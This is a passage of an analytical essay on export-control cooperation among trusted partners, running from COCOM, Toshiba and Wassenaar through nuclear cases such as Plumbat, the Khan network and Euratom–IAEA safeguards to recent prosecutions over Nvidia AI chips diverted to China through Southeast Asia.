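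Later that month, Swedish officials held more of the equipment at the port of Helsingborg an hour before it was due to leave, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sweden deciding whether computer goes back to US*. Sweden then had to decide whether it could return the goods. The VAX was a general-purpose computer, probably most valuable to the Soviet Union for designing chips, although newspapers described the computers as a missile guidance system. Both seizures depended on American intelligence and the goodwill of foreign port officials.

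Mueller's routes ran through countries where American goods arrived under licence. Exporters could also route goods through Canada, a COCOM member to which most dual-use goods went without a licence. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-Canada border called computer link for USSR* reported Roger Urbanski of the US Customs Service as saying that smugglers had sent millions of dollars' worth of computer technology to the Soviet Union across the bridges near Buffalo.

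### Pressure on the neutral states

In 1981 Finland was the fifth-largest exporter of high technology to the Soviet Union, after West Germany, Japan, France and Italy, which were all COCOM members. Finnish trade with the Soviet Union was subject to official quotas, each exporter needed government permission, and the central bank handled every payment. These rules existed to balance trade and protect jobs, but they also made it hard to pass on Western goods unnoticed. In *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War*, Jensen-Eriksen (2019) cites a 1979 memorandum in which the Finnish security police suspected that substantial amounts of embargoed technology were crossing the country. By the mid-1980s, however, American officials were privately telling the Finns that they knew of no substantial leakage.

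The Americans pressed Finland anyway. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told the Finnish foreign ministry in 1986 that allied governments and companies would not accept tighter rules if the Soviet Union could buy from a country outside COCOM. He was worried that strict partners would loosen their own controls when they saw the sales going elsewhere. This differs from the weakest-route model, in which a lax country matters because traders go there.

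The United States put pressure on neutral countries mainly through their access to American technology. In 1984 the Pentagon held up a Finnish order for missile night sights while it discussed re-exports. It warned Austria that without tighter controls the country would have to live on "pastries and 1950s machinery". Sweden had a defence agency monitor firms' compliance, and American licensing officials considered only the Swedish applications that this agency had approved. As a reward, the United States offered "Gold Card" status, which Congress had made available in 1985 and which spared a country's companies an individual licence for each purchase. Once one neutral country had this status, companies in the others were at a disadvantage, so each agreement put pressure on the remaining governments to reach one too.

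COCOM had meanwhile graded about 20 outside countries by their attitude to its aims and the quality of their controls.

| COCOM's assessment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Shares COCOM's aims | Australia, New Zealand |
| Shares the aims but lacks adequate controls | South Korea, South Africa |
| Neutral, does not share the aims, but applies some controls | Sweden, Switzerland, Austria, Ireland |
| Does not share the aims and applies few if any controls | Singapore, Malaysia, India |
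| Too little information | Hong Kong |
| Has a special ideological attachment to target countries | None named |

The grading distinguishes alliance with the United States from strength of controls more clearly than many later lists of partners do. Because South Korea was an American ally with weak controls and neutral Sweden had some, a licensing official concerned only with leakage might have preferred Sweden. Europeans who met the National Academies panel in 1986 were already more worried about South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia than about the European neutrals. Singapore and Malaysia were central to the AI chip cases forty years later.

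The United States wanted all such countries to do four things: stop unauthorised re-exports of COCOM goods, monitor the use of goods whose re-export they had approved, control equivalent products of their own, and help with enforcement. By 1987 no agreement came close to this. The European neutrals agreed to control selected goods from COCOM countries, but in most cases not the equivalents their own firms made.

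### The dispute of 1987

The National Academies panel called surveillance of exports to countries outside COCOM "the weakest link in the multilateral system". COCOM members mostly agreed on what not to sell to the Soviet Union, but differed widely in how carefully they controlled sales of the same goods to countries such as Austria or Singapore. The United States responded by claiming the right to control re-exports of American goods, even from allied countries, which the panel thought was a mistake.

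The panel's main argument was that if a government on the spot cannot stop a dubious sale, officials in Washington are unlikely to do better. It found that firms in COCOM countries often ignored the American rule, especially when a product had little American content. The allies also made equally advanced equipment, so controlling only American goods did not address most of the problem.

The panel believed the rule also did harm. The allies were angrier than the burden warranted because they took the re-export controls to mean that Washington did not trust them. European companies told the panel they were trying to design American parts out of their products, and the National Academies warned that American suppliers would find it hard to win back a market once a customer had switched. The Europeans accepted the need to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union but disputed how much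 counted as strategic and who should police it.

The National Academies panel proposed a "community of common controls", whose members would apply the same strict controls to exports leaving the group and trade much more freely with each other. In time the group would have to include advanced countries outside COCOM. The panel recognised that a country might prefer to stay out and profit from unrestricted trade. Members would then have to control exports to that country strictly, which would protect the group only if they all did so.

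The panel thought this would work only if the control list were shorter. Any member could veto removing an item as well as adding one, so one government could keep controls in place that the others no longer believed in and might quietly neglect. The panel wanted to keep the unanimity rule for additions but relax it for removals. It also wanted COCOM to keep a searchable file of past decisions, so that a government could see how the others had treated a similar case.

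The Toshiba sale, which became public the same year, gave opponents of the proposal an argument against it. Inside a common wall, American machine tools could have gone freely to Japan and Norway, where their protection would have depended on licensing offices that had just accepted false descriptions of some of the most sensitive machines on the list. The sale also undercut the panel's judgment that COCOM was "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" on trade with the Soviet bloc and that sales to third countries were the more serious problem, because Toshiba Machine had sold directly to the Soviet Union.

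American re-export controls did not apply to the machines, though, because the machines contained no American goods or technology. Wrubel concluded that the United States could not pursue export controls alone. Washington's leverage was access to the American market. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios on the Capitol lawn, and Senator Jake Garn proposed banning imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg for two to five years. Congress included the Garn amendment in the 1988 trade act.

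The Reagan administration opposed the sanctions bills. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1987), it blamed the diversions on weak national control systems and argued that the allied governments had to fix them. American companies also lobbied against the import ban. Apple, for example, depended on Toshiba for a printer that no other supplier made. Wrubel objected that other countries might retaliate against American firms, and that allies would be less willing to cooperate if Washington alone decided who had broken the rules.

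The outcome partly supports both sides. Japan and Norway reformed their systems within months, while their companies faced the threat of sanctions, and requests through COCOM would probably not have worked as fast. But the improvement came from stricter licensing in Tokyo and Oslo, where the panel had said the problem lay. The threat worked because both governments feared losing valuable exports, and it would have carried much less weight against a country with little to lose in the American market.

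*The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, Wallerstein and Snyder's historical appendix to the National Academies' 1991 follow-up study, examines this question of leverage. In 1949 the United States had a virtual monopoly on many of the technologies it controlled and could afford to police them alone. Under the Battle Act of 1951, it could also threaten to cut off aid to any country that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. The recovery of Europe and Japan weakened both forms of pressure. The appendix treats the need for a new policy as given, since the military threat that had held COCOM together was also receding.

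### Wassenaar

When COCOM's members replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, they gave up joint review of individual sales. Japan would not need the other members' approval today to sell nine-axis milling machines to a country of concern. The arrangement also has no agreed target country. It exists to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms, but its members disagree about which countries' build-ups are destabilising.

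The main safeguard against undercutting is the denial notice. When a member refuses to license an item on the sensitive part of the dual-use list for export to a non-member, it tells the other members within 60 days. It reports refusals for less sensitive dual-use items in summary twice a year. Another member may still approve the same sale. If the approved sale is essentially identical to one refused in the previous three years, the approving member has to tell the others, but it has up to 60 days after the approval to do so, and the item may have shipped by then.

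Denial notices also work badly with exemptions, because when a suspicious order needs no licence, there is no refusal to report to the other members.

Wassenaar's consensus rule adds a further problem. COCOM also required unanimity, but its members had a common adversary. Russia is a member of Wassenaar and can block additions to the control list. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other members have had little prospect of agreeing with it on controls over the newest military technologies. China is not a member and has no veto, but Russia's interest in weakening American technology controls can have much the same effect as a Chinese veto.

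Governments have therefore begun to adopt new controls nationally, using matching text worked out among themselves. Spain, France, the United Kingdom and Canada introduced very similar controls on quantum computers in 2023 and 2024, with thresholds starting at 34 quantum bits. The United States followed in September 2024 with controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and other items that were not on the Wassenaar list.

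The new licence requirements covered almost every country, including close allies, but countries with equivalent controls could qualify for License Exception Implemented Export Controls. A British laboratory can receive an American quantum component without waiting for a licence because the British government controls re-exports of that component, while a laboratory in a country without such a rule may have to apply for one. Like the Gold Card of 1985, the exemption benefits companies only if their government adopts the required controls, which gives them a reason to lobby for those controls.

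Adopting a control on quantum computers cost most governments little, because their companies sold hardly any to China. A government whose companies earn billions from Chinese customers would need a much larger reward, or a threat, to restrict those sales. Matching national controls also lack some of the procedures that even Wassenaar has. No treaty binds the participants, and a government can drop or reinterpret its rule without asking the others.

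### Chipmaking equipment

Chipmaking machines are the clearest current example of an important technology that partners control differently. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, share most of the advanced market with ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and the Dutch government has never let it ship these to China. The United States restricted its own companies' sales of less advanced but still capable equipment in October 2022. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same that September for ASML's better immersion lithography machines, the next most advanced kind.

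The three countries' rules differed. Japan and the Netherlands mainly controlled machines by their technical characteristics. The United States also controlled customers, so an American company was barred from selling even many ordinary tools to a listed Chinese chip plant. A Japanese or Dutch company could often sell the same plant a machine that fell below its own government's threshold.

Washington could have closed this gap through its foreign direct product rule, under which BIS claims authority over foreign-made goods. On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the rule to a wide range of chipmaking equipment bound for China and to sales to certain listed Chinese plants. It exempted equipment exported from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. A machine shipped from Singapore to a listed Chinese plant could therefore need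 an American licence, while a similar machine shipped from the Netherlands needed whatever licence Dutch law required.

China kept buying heavily from the exempt countries. ASML's sales to China grew from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, when China accounted for 36% of its revenue. In October 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on China reported that Chinese customers had spent $38 billion in 2024 on chipmaking equipment from the five leading American, Dutch and Japanese makers, 66% more than in 2022. The committee found that differences between the three countries' rules had let Dutch and Japanese makers supply Chinese companies that American makers could not.

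These figures do not measure leakage through the exemption, because they include the American makers' own sales and much of the equipment was for ordinary chips that no government was trying to stop. Chinese chipmakers were also stockpiling ahead of further restrictions, and all of the growth up to 2024 came before the December rule took effect. The committee's comparison of customers is the most relevant finding for trusted partners, because it identifies sales that the United States had forbidden and its partners allowed. Unlike Toshiba's, these sales were legal where they took place, so better policing in Tokyo or The Hague would not have prevented them.

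The gap narrowed somewhat on 1 April 2025, when the Netherlands began requiring licences for more types of measuring and inspection equipment. China still accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales that year. In October the company forecast that its Chinese sales would fall significantly in 2026, after what it called very strong business in 2024 and 2025.

Ending the exemption would reopen the 1987 argument, but the United States would have more legal leverage. American law did not apply to Toshiba's milling machines because they contained nothing American. ASML's lithography machines use light sources from its San Diego subsidiary, so the company would find an American requirement hard to avoid. As the National Academies panel described, allied governments would resent a foreign veto over their exports, and their companies would look for suppliers outside the United States.

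## Nuclear trade among trusted suppliers

COCOM's members examined a sale before the goods left but seldom checked the goods afterward. Nuclear suppliers also have the goods inspected after delivery. Under this system, called safeguards, the holder of nuclear material keeps accounts of it, and inspectors compare the accounts with what is on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, founded in 1957, carries out these inspections worldwide. Foreign Policy's *Heavy Water Cheaters* (1987) explains that suppliers usually ask a buyer to pledge peaceful use and to consent to inspection.

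Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy organisation, was created in 1958 with a common market in nuclear material and its own inspectors to police it. The US State Department accepted Euratom's right to inspect its own members. Sterling Cole, the American who was the IAEA's first director, fought the decision, arguing that other regions would demand the same right. In 1968, 200 tons of uranium disappeared from Euratom's market.

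### The Plumbat affair

Israel had reason to buy uranium quietly for its reactor at Dimona in the Negev desert, which was built with French help, ran on natural uranium and produced plutonium. France supplied the first fuel, but in 1963 it began holding back deliveries because Israel would not agree to buy only from France, according to diplomatic papers in the National Security Archive's *The Israel-Argentina Yellowcake Connection* (2013). Israel turned to Argentina, which sold it 80 to 100 tons of yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium oxide, without requiring inspections. When Washington complained, Argentine officials said they could put strict conditions only on future sales. A French official told the American embassy in January 1964 that Israel's most likely other sources were Argentina and Belgium.

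In March 1968 a small West German firm, Asmara Chemie, signed a contract to buy 200 tons of yellowcake for $3.7 million from the Belgian company Société Générale des Minerais. TIME's *Uranium*, a 1977 investigation of the affair, reported that Asmara had never bought uranium before. A Canadian intelligence analyst had estimated in 1964 that Israel's Dimona reactor needed 16 to 20 tons of uranium a year, so the order would have fuelled it for roughly a decade.

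Asmara first named a company in Casablanca as the recipient. Morocco was outside the Community, so the shipment would have needed a special permit. In August the parties replaced the Moroccan company with SAICA, a paint manufacturer in Milan that had never used uranium either. SAICA was to mix the uranium with another substance and return it to Asmara in the same drums. On paper the uranium would now stay inside the Community, so the shipment no longer needed the permit.

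Euratom still had to approve the contract, but journalists later found that its review was minimal. Its supply office handled the review, not its inspectors. A lawyer there spoke informally to the seller, asked for a letter from Asmara confirming the details, and checked with technical staff that uranium could serve as a catalyst in chemical production, as Asmara claimed. Nobody looked into Asmara itself. The seller made sure that Asmara could pay but took no interest in SAICA. Euratom approved the deal on 30 October.

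Company and port records establish the outline of the voyage. Biscayne Traders, a shipping company registered in Liberia that August, bought the freighter *Scheersberg A* in September. On 17 November the ship left Antwerp for Genoa with 560 drums marked "plumbat", which suggested a lead compound. It never reached Genoa, and on 2 December it docked empty at Iskenderun in Turkey. Dan Ert was not Biscayne's first president, but he held the post for more than a year. After his arrest in Norway in 1973, he admitted that he was an Israeli agent.

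The transfer at sea is reconstructed from a secondhand account. One of TIME's unnamed sources had met a man in Ivory Coast who said he had been in the crew. He said the ship met an Israeli vessel at night between Cyprus and Turkey, and the crews transferred the drums while two gunboats stood by. Ert reportedly told the Norwegian police that his ship had carried uranium to Israel, and later denied saying it. TIME also reported that the West German government had agreed to let Israel disguise the purchase as private business, which Bonn would neither confirm nor deny. Israel's atomic energy department denied any connection with the disappearance, according to JTA's *Senate Committee May Probe Missing Cargo of Uranium*. Ert's role and Dimona's need for fuel make Israel by far the most likely destination, but none of the records traces the drums beyond Antwerp.

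About two months after the ship sailed, Euratom sent SAICA a routine inquiry about the cargo. According to TIME, SAICA replied that nothing had arrived, and Euratom opened an investigation. In another account, SAICA left letters unanswered, officials blamed the Italian post, and seven months passed before Euratom was sure the cargo was lost. Even at two months, about six weeks had passed since the ship docked empty in Turkey.

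Euratom could check accounts and visit plants, but it had no police powers. Asmara told Euratom's safeguards director that it had bought the uranium for a client who later changed the delivery instructions. Asmara's lawyers then refused to name the client, citing commercial confidentiality. Euratom passed the case to the national police forces, and the West German investigation stopped abruptly soon after it began in 1969. At the end of that year the European Commission closed the file and kept the loss secret.

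The secret lasted until 1977, when Paul Leventhal, a former lawyer for a US Senate committee, disclosed it at a conference in Salzburg. The Commission answered a question about it from Socialist members of the European Parliament in *Statement by Dr. Guido Brunner, Member of the Commission* (1977). Two weeks later, Tam Dalyell MP complained in the British Parliament that people had listened to Brunner and other officials "with increasing disbelief and unease" (Hansard, 1977). The minister replied that the government shared his concern.

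American officials took the loss calmly because yellowcake needs much further processing before it can be used in a weapon. But Israel had reason to go to some trouble for uranium that came without inspections or promises about its use. The Community's control was weakest at the approval stage. A call from an official to SAICA in Milan might well have stopped the sale, because the company's chairman later said he had wondered about the deal at the time.

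### Heavy water

Dimona also needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. With it, a reactor can run on natural uranium, so the owner does not need an enrichment plant. A reactor like Dimona loses only about 0.5% of its heavy water a year, so nearly nine-tenths of the original load remains after 24 years. A supplier that wants the water to stay in peaceful use therefore has to hold the buyer to its promise for decades.

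In the early 1960s only Norway and the United States had heavy water to export. Norway had sold some to Britain, which decided not to use it. Supporters of Israel in Norway, including a former defence minister, set up a company called Noratom to buy it back. They quietly obtained a licence from the Norwegian foreign ministry, and Noratom shipped 20 tons from Britain straight to Israel. Israel promised to use the heavy water peacefully and to allow inspections. British files made public in 2005 showed that officials in London had thought it over-zealous to demand their own safeguards and had treated the sale as Norway's responsibility, although the heavy water left from a British port.

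Norway used its right to inspect the heavy water it had sold to Israel only once, in 1961, when the water was still in barrels and the reactor had not started. By the time Norway asked to inspect it again, in 1987, the technician Mordechai Vanunu had given a British newspaper photographs of what he said was a bomb factory at Dimona. Israel refused. In 1990 it agreed to sell about half of the water back, but no one had inspected the water since 1961.

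Foreign Policy argues by elimination that Norwegian heavy water must have been used to make Israel's bombs. Dimona, which opened in 1963, was the only Israeli plant that used heavy water by the ton and Israel's only source of plutonium. The argument is strong, but the article also says France had probably agreed to supply the first load with the reactor. The French journalist Pierre Péan wrote that France secretly sent a few tons of Norwegian heavy water to Israel in 1960. His account is the only known evidence of this transfer, which does not appear in American or Norwegian records. If his account is true, France broke a promise not to re-export the water without permission.

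The United States sent Israel 3.9 tons of heavy water in 1963 under a similar pledge. IAEA officials said in the 1980s that the water was still in Israel and under inspection, but the agency had done almost no checks on heavy water until the late 1970s. The earliest American records list the destination under a code that then stood for Dimona. A later list assigned the same code to a research institute in Haifa, so it is unclear from these records where the water had been.

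Norway placed fewer conditions on France, a NATO ally. It sold France more than 140 tons of heavy water between 1950 and 1965 without inspection rights or a general pledge of peaceful use. France certified the end use of each shipment and promised not to re-export the water without permission. In 1967 and 1968 France started two reactors that made tritium for thermonuclear weapons, each needing 60 to 80 tons of heavy water. The only French heavy water plant opened in December 1967 and could make at most 25 tons a year, so the reactors must have started on imported water, either Norwegian or American. Norway would not tell Foreign Policy whether the certificates ruled out military use, so it is impossible to say whether France violated them.

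Brokers used the same gap in the 1980s. In 1983 the West German dealer Alfred Hempel bought 15 tons of Norwegian heavy water with West Germany as the declared destination. The cargo went to Basel instead and was then flown through the Gulf to Bombay. India needed heavy water for reactors that were not subject to inspection. A few years later Romania bought 12.5 tons from Norway and passed it on to India. Norway traced these diversions only in 1988 and then stopped its exports. A check on delivery in West Germany would have exposed Hempel within days, but a similar check would not have caught the Romanian sale, because that water did reach the declared buyer.

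### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the uranium enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands owned jointly. The three governments shared enrichment technology with one another under a treaty. Khan took home designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. From the late 1980s he and a group of businessmen sold the same technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

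Libya ordered thousands of centrifuges, more than Khan's own laboratory could make, so his network divided the work among suppliers. Its main organiser outside Pakistan was Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai and married to a Malaysian. In 2001 he arranged for Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian firm known as SCOPE, to make 14 types of component. A Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, supervised production at the factory, and a Singapore subsidiary of a German company supplied the aluminium. SCOPE shipped the parts to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. The firm said it had believed they were for oil and gas equipment, and the Malaysian police accepted this.

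In Dubai the parts went into new shipments for Libya. American and British intelligence, which had sources inside the network, tracked one shipment to the German-owned freighter *BBC China*. In October 2003 the owner agreed to divert the ship to Taranto in Italy, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. They missed a container of Turkish-made components, which sailed on to Libya. Libya announced in December that it would give up its weapons programme, and reported the missed container when it arrived the following March.

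Malaysia supplied a workshop, and Dubai supplied company addresses and a busy port where a shipment's papers could be changed. Europeans supplied much of the skill, the machine tools and some of the parts that were hardest to make. A supplier government watching for finished centrifuges would not have seen one in any of these contributions.

Weak law, the usual explanation for why such networks choose a particular country, explains why SCOPE could work openly in Malaysia better than it explains why Tahir went there. Malaysia had no general law controlling exports of dual-use goods until 2010, so SCOPE needed no licence and faced no charges. The authorities held Tahir for four years under a security law that allowed detention without trial, because he had committed no export offence under Malaysian law. His family and business connections led him to Malaysia, which also had competent machine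 shops and plenty of legitimate trade with Dubai. Many countries had equally weak laws but none of these advantages. The network also bought from firms and individuals in Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa, all of which had export controls and belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Several of these suppliers later went to prison.

In April 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports and transshipment of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution applied to countries outside the supplier groups, but left each government to write and enforce its own law. The UAE passed its export control law in 2007.

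### The waiver for India

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group normally refuse nuclear exports to countries that keep any of their nuclear work outside IAEA inspection, but in 2008 the group made an exception for India. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement in which most countries renounced nuclear weapons, and it had tested bombs in 1974 and 1998. The 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had built and the United States had supplied with heavy water, both for peaceful purposes.

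The United States argued that India had not passed its technology to others and was a democracy worth having as a partner. India agreed to place 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building under inspection by 2014, and repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. Six smaller members, among them Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, wanted the waiver to lapse automatically if India tested again. After American pressure, they accepted a text that provided only for consultation.

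Opponents expected imported fuel to help India's weapons programme even if none of it was diverted. India mined too little uranium for all its reactors, several of which were running at about half capacity. An ordinary 220-megawatt Indian power reactor uses some 30 tons of natural uranium a year. If that uranium is instead irradiated briefly for weapons, each ton yields a little under a kilogram of plutonium, and a simple bomb takes about five kilograms. Foreign fuel for one such reactor could therefore free enough Indian uranium for five or six bombs a year. Inspectors cannot detect this, because the imported fuel stays where India declared it to be.

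Ashley Tellis, an American analyst who favoured the deal, replied in 2006 that India already had enough uranium in the ground for any arsenal it was likely to want. He argued that India's mines, reactors and reprocessing plants limited its arsenal, and that imported fuel would not directly expand them. India's two plutonium production reactors needed only about 35 tons of uranium a year between them.

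The two sides differ most over the eight power reactors that India kept outside inspection. In 2006 the physicists Zia Mian, A. H. Nayyar, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana calculated that India could make up to 200 kilograms of weapons plutonium a year by running one of them on short fuel cycles. That would take roughly 200 tons of uranium, which India could hardly have spared from its own mines while fuelling its other reactors. Uranium imports made this practical, but India does not appear to have done it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put India's arsenal at 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025, an increase of six or seven a year, which is close to what India's dedicated reactors and existing plutonium could support. But outsiders base these warhead estimates partly on assumed plutonium output, so the estimates are weak evidence that India did not use its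 power reactors this way.

The waiver also weakened the suppliers' case against exceptions for other countries. In 2010 China confirmed that it would build two more power reactors in Pakistan, which had no waiver. China said the reactors were covered by an agreement it had made before joining the group. Other members objected but did not stop the sale.

### Outside inspectors in Euratom

Unlike India, Euratom's members accepted outside verification, though they bargained hard over the terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection, and the Euratom governments did not want a second inspectorate to replace or duplicate their own. In 1967, during this dispute and a year before the *Scheersberg A* sailed, the *Study on the Comparison between IAEA and Euratom Safeguards* rated Euratom's control as tighter and more complex than the IAEA's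 and the two sets of methods as compatible. The French-language paper, now in the European Union's archives, probably came from Euratom's own staff, who had an interest in that conclusion.

The governments, Euratom and the IAEA signed a verification agreement on 5 April 1973. Euratom had to rewrite its regulations before the agreement could take effect, and the new rules came into force only in January 1977, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1977)519* (1977). Britain and France, which had nuclear weapons, negotiated separate agreements.

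Under the 1973 agreement, Euratom continued to collect the plants' accounts and inspect the plants, and it passed its reports to the IAEA. The IAEA had to take these findings into account and was to send its own inspectors mainly when Euratom's were there. It kept the right to make independent measurements so that it did not have to rely on Euratom's findings. In practice, inspectors from both organisations often did the same job in the same plant, which raised costs for both and annoyed the operators.

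The IAEA and Euratom agreed on a "New Partnership Approach" in April 1992. Under its principle of one job, one person, only one of them would send an inspector when a task needed just one. They planned inspections together, shared cameras, seals and laboratories, and trained staff jointly. Each still had to reach its own conclusion from the data, and the IAEA kept the right to check Euratom's work by sampling it.

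The Euratom states gave up being the only judges of their own compliance. They also gave up some confidentiality, since accounts that had stayed within the Community now went to the IAEA in Vienna. The IAEA gave up the full separate inspections it carried out in most other countries, and after 1992 it also depended on Euratom's inspectors for some of the evidence it used to judge Euratom's members. It could accept this because it had access to the raw data and could repeat a measurement. If it had received only Euratom's conclusions, it would again have been relying on the bloc to judge itself.

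The agreement would probably not have caught the Plumbat shipment of yellowcake. Full IAEA inspection starts only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, and yellowcake is not that pure.

Cole's prediction that other regions would want their own inspectors came partly true in 1991, when Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspectorate. Unlike Euratom in 1958, they agreed to let the IAEA verify the inspectorate's work in the year it was set up.

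## AI chips re-exported through partner countries

For most of the period from 2023 to 2026, an American company could ship Nvidia's best chips to Singapore or Malaysia without asking for permission. Chip exporters also lacked an equivalent to the inspections that nuclear suppliers could use to count uranium.

### Why the route existed

In October 2022, BIS first required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to dozens of other countries, including Vietnam and the Gulf states, and added the headquarters rule. The extension did not cover Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. For exporters, this amounted to an exemption, although BIS had not examined these five countries and approved them as trusted partners.

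An export to Kuala Lumpur therefore broke the law only if the exporter knew, or had good reason to suspect, that the chips would go on to China, or if the buyer had a Chinese parent. Paperwork can hide both the onward shipment and the Chinese parent. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers a Los Angeles prosecution in which the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Their documents looked valid when they left the United States because exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time.

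The caps in the AI Diffusion Rule would have closed part of this gap, but BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, and the five countries remained exempt from licensing for another year and a half.

In July 2025 the Financial Times found dealers in China selling servers with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips for about $489,000, roughly 50% above the American price. A trader who bought a server at the American price, about $326,000, would make $163,000 before expenses. If moving it cost $5,000 and detection meant losing the server and the sale, the trader would break even at a 32% chance of being caught. This calculation leaves out the risk of prison, which matters much more to a dealer living in California than to a broker in a country that does not extradite to the United States.

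### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds them around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of the alleged scheme to around October 2023, the month BIS widened its licence requirement.

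Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and got executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers in its name. The defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records showing the company as the end user, so that the orders would pass Super Micro's internal approval. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers held H100, H200 and B200 chips, all of which needed a licence for export to China that nobody had.

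Based on the declared facts, American officials had little reason to stop the shipments. Exporting the chips to Taiwan or most of Southeast Asia required no licence. Company-1 was a working business that placed and paid for real orders, so checking that the buyer existed would not have exposed the scheme.

Prosecutors allege that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculated that the company provided about a twentieth of Super Micro's revenue over the period. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The caps in the AI Diffusion Rule were due to start just after that, which may explain the hurry.

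Super Micro's compliance staff noticed how fast the orders were growing, put holds on shipments and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted, while Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

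The buyer still had to show the auditors some servers, so the defendants allegedly filled the warehouses with thousands of non-working copies of Super Micro's machines. In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, although the real ones had already gone to China. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 17,000 chips. Prosecutors allege that one of the auditors was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

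In December the Commerce Department sent its own inspector. The day before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the dummies by loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to other boxes or machines. Prosecutors say Sun posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, dates the plea to 8 October 2026, and EconoTimes dates the written plea agreement to 12 November. The agreement requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Sentencing is set for 8 September 2027.

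Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Liaw is due in court in May 2027. Chang is still at large and, prosecutors say, lives in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, whose chief executive says the three deceived the company. In August 2026, the company said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

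Sun's plea makes it hard to dispute that someone diverted servers and staged dummy servers to hide the diversion. It does not establish that Liaw directed the scheme or that all $2.5 billion of equipment reached China, and prosecutors still have to prove Liaw's part to a jury.

### Other prosecutions

EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five federal cases. Some have pleaded guilty, courts have entered judgments, and in one case a judge has excluded key evidence. The table compares three of the other American cases with the one in Singapore. Quartz (2026) reported the value of the Houston shipments and the route through Malaysia and Thailand.

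| Case | Alleged route | Equipment | Value | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | From California to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, then to China | H100 chips and high-end graphics cards | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Property company posing as the buyer; goods sent through Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100 chips exported; attempts to export H100s and H200s | About $3.9 million in payments from China | Four people charged, November 2025 |
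| Hao Global, Houston | Warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN" | H100 and H200 chips | At least $160 million | Company and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025; two others charged that December |
| Singapore | Servers supplied to Singapore firms and sent on to Malaysia | Dell and Super Micro servers thought to contain Nvidia chips | About $390 million | Three men charged with fraud, February 2025 |

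In early October 2026, Constantin reported, prosecutors charged another Californian with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

The Los Angeles and Tampa defendants allegedly lied about who would use the chips. Prosecutors say Janford, an estate agency, had never completed a property deal, so a licensing officer who asked why it wanted hundreds of AI chips would probably have refused the application. In the Houston case, the lie was about the goods. A licence requirement for Malaysia does not stop a box that customs officers believe contains cheap adapters, so catching that kind of smuggler takes border inspection or a tip.

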